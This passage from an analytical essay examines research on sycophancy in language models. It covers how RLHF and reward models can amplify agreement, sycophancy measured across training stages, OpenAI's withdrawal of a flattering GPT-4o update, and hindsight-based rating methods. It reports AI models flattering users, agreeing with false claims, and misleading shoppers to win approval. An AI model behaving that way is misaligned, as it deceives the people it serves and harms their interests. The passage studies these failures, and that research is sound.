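The most studied gap between approval and interests is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them even when they are wrong. The usual explanation is that people reward agreement, so training on their preferences teaches models to agree. Three papers from 2026 test parts of that explanation and reach different conclusions about how much preferences contribute to sycophancy.

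Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a learned reward makes sycophancy worse. Suppose a student's draft credits *Middlemarch* to Charlotte Brontë, and the untrained assistant agrees 30% of the time. If the reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher than correction and the penalty weight β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7, so the assistant now agrees 54% of the time. If correction scored 0.5 higher instead, agreement would fall to 14%. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result for answers whose scores vary. Provided the untrained assistant sometimes agrees with such an error, training makes agreement more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average of exp(r/β) than correcting ones, where r is an answer's score.

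How strongly people prefer agreement matters here, as well as how many comparisons it wins. Suppose that in nine out of ten comparisons, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, but in the tenth the agreement is so foolish that only 1% do. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average advantage of agreement is 0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −0.09. The reward model then gives correction the higher average reward, even though agreement wins nine comparisons out of ten.

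Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions from existing tests, including TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, after adding a user's mistaken belief to each question. They generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average, and choosing the best-scoring of more and more answers increased sycophancy. On the remaining questions, which were the majority, the corrections scored higher on average and the same selection reduced sycophancy.

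Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta examined the human comparisons directly in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to score how much each answer agreed with the user and to judge whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92% of the time.

| Dataset | Who compared the answers | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap |
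|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers for Anthropic | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

In the remaining comparisons, both answers agreed equally. People's preference for agreement was therefore weak, and much of it was for agreement with true claims. But it was strong in some cases where agreement does harm. When a user in Chatbot Arena made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study people's differing values, the gap for such claims was 2.3 points in the other direction. The datasets differ in both their questions and their raters, so we can't tell from this comparison which caused the difference. It does suggest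 that the preferences a developer finds depend a good deal on how the developer asks about them.

### Sycophancy before preference training

If preference training were the main cause of sycophancy, models should be much less sycophantic before it than after. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The first stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests with good answers, and preference training follows. Two of the models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, also went through a final stage that rewarded answers when they passed a software check.

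The researchers used three tests. SycEval measures how often a model gives up a correct answer in maths or medicine when the user disputes it. A test by Ethan Perez and colleagues measures how often a model sides with the user's stated opinions, so 50% would be neutral. ELEPHANT covers personal advice and measures behaviours such as validating people's feelings and accepting their version of events. The figures below are percentages, and higher figures mean more sycophancy.

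| Test and model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval: SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval: OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval: Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions: SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions: OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions: Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
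| ELEPHANT: SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT: OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT: Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The biggest increases on ELEPHANT came before preference training, but OLMo 3's biggest increase on opinions came after it. Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy, and measured how strongly the training examples activated it. Instruction examples activated it about as strongly as preference examples did, and training used 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples.

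This is good evidence against blaming preference training alone, at least for small models, but people's preferences could still contribute. Other AI models wrote much of the instruction data, and developers had already trained those models on preferences, so the data could have carried over a tendency to agree. In the preference data for all three models, the preferred answers also activated the sycophancy direction more strongly than the rejected ones.

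The results conflict less with Shapira and colleagues' theory than the papers' titles suggest. If reward models score agreement higher on a minority of questions and correction higher on the rest, preference training should raise sycophancy in some tests and lower it in others, as it did here. For anyone deciding whether to trust approval, where the problem began matters less than whether approval would correct it, and in these nine cases it mostly did not.

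The problem can also arise when an AI judge replaces human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write marking instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using an AI judge that followed such instructions. For all 20 values, the copy whose judge stressed the value agreed inappropriately more often than the copy whose judge stressed its opposite, with averages of 39.9% and 36.9%. The researchers had picked these values because they expected them to cause problems, and 20 values chosen at random had mixed effects. A developer who wants a written principle to protect students' learning should therefore check how the judge applies it.

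Sycophancy can also increase with no further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those who seemed open to it. Models may therefore be less likely to tell a student that her argument fails when she most needs to hear it.

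### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. Users soon complained and shared examples of it praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In early May it published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

OpenAI wrote that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well in the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, and it released the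 update because the test results and user feedback were good. It later called that the wrong decision and said it would treat sycophancy as a reason to block a release.

Shapira and colleagues consider such accounts from developers consistent with their theory. They also conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote a request also rates the answer, because that person may share the answer's mistake. This would apply to thumbs-up ratings, which users give to answers to their own requests, but nobody has tested the conjecture yet. OpenAI's explanation is the company's own account of several changes made at once, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed.

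Users approved of flattery in single answers and short trials but objected when they saw it repeatedly, so the episode doesn't show a lasting preference for it. A preferentist could fairly say that users' considered preference was against flattery all along, and that OpenAI had measured the wrong preference.

### Ratings given later or on reflection

Developers could try to measure people's considered preferences by changing when and how they ask. A small step is to ask people what they want instead of inferring it from their behaviour. Smitha Milli and colleagues did this with Twitter users in a study published in 2025, and found that users did not want the political posts that the site's engagement-based ranking chose for them. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted improved the feed by their own standards and reduced the anger and hostility in it, but it may also have strengthened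 echo chambers, so users were not necessarily better informed.

People can also judge an answer better once they know what came of it. In *RLHS*, Kaiqu Liang, Haimin Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed a training method based on this, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and tested it on chatbots that advise people on what to buy, where to eat and which courses to take. If customers rate a shopping assistant immediately, it can earn approval by implying that a product has a feature it lacks, because they find out only after buying it. The researchers instead had an AI model simulate what would happen next and showed raters this outcome before they gave a rating. In their experiments, including one with human participants, training on these later ratings produced assistants that misled people less and served their goals better than training on immediate ratings did.

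That is a gain, and it doesn't require waiting for the consequences. But it works best when the outcome is obvious once someone sees it, such as a television lacking a promised feature. For the essay, the simulator would have to predict how well a student will write next year after a term of guidance, and the rater would have to care about that improvement.

Students may misjudge how much they have learned, even after the lesson. In a 2019 experiment in Harvard physics classes, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues found that students learned more from working actively on problems than from a polished lecture, but felt they had learned less. The Turkish pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so a developer who relied on their ratings would have missed the harm that showed up in their exam marks.

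Developers can therefore measure outcomes as well as opinions. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes and having assistants check in with users periodically, but they tested neither. A randomised trial they cite, by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025), shows why later measurements are useful. About 2,300 people in Britain talked to a chatbot, some about a personal problem and others about their hobbies. Three-quarters of those who received personal advice said they had followed it, which looks like strong approval. Two to three weeks later, their wellbeing was no higher than that of people who had talked about hobbies.

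Late ratings also have a practical weakness, which is that many people never give them. Suppose 40 out of 100 students regret having had their essays written for them. If three-quarters of the contented students answer a survey in May but only a quarter of the regretful ones do, 45 contented students and 10 regretful ones will reply. The developer would estimate that 18% of the students have regrets, when 40% do. A compulsory exam avoids this problem, but it measures only what the examiner chose to test.

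Kleinberg and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of evidence, since even a small amount of extra data can help a platform interpret its plentiful records of behaviour. An assistant's developer could test the writing of a few thousand students after a year and ask them which kind of help they now wish they had received. If the students who scored best also wished they had received more guidance, a preferentist and a defender of merit goods could accept the same reward. But the nursing student might score poorly on the test and still be glad she never wrote the essay, and the developer would then have to choose which result to train on.
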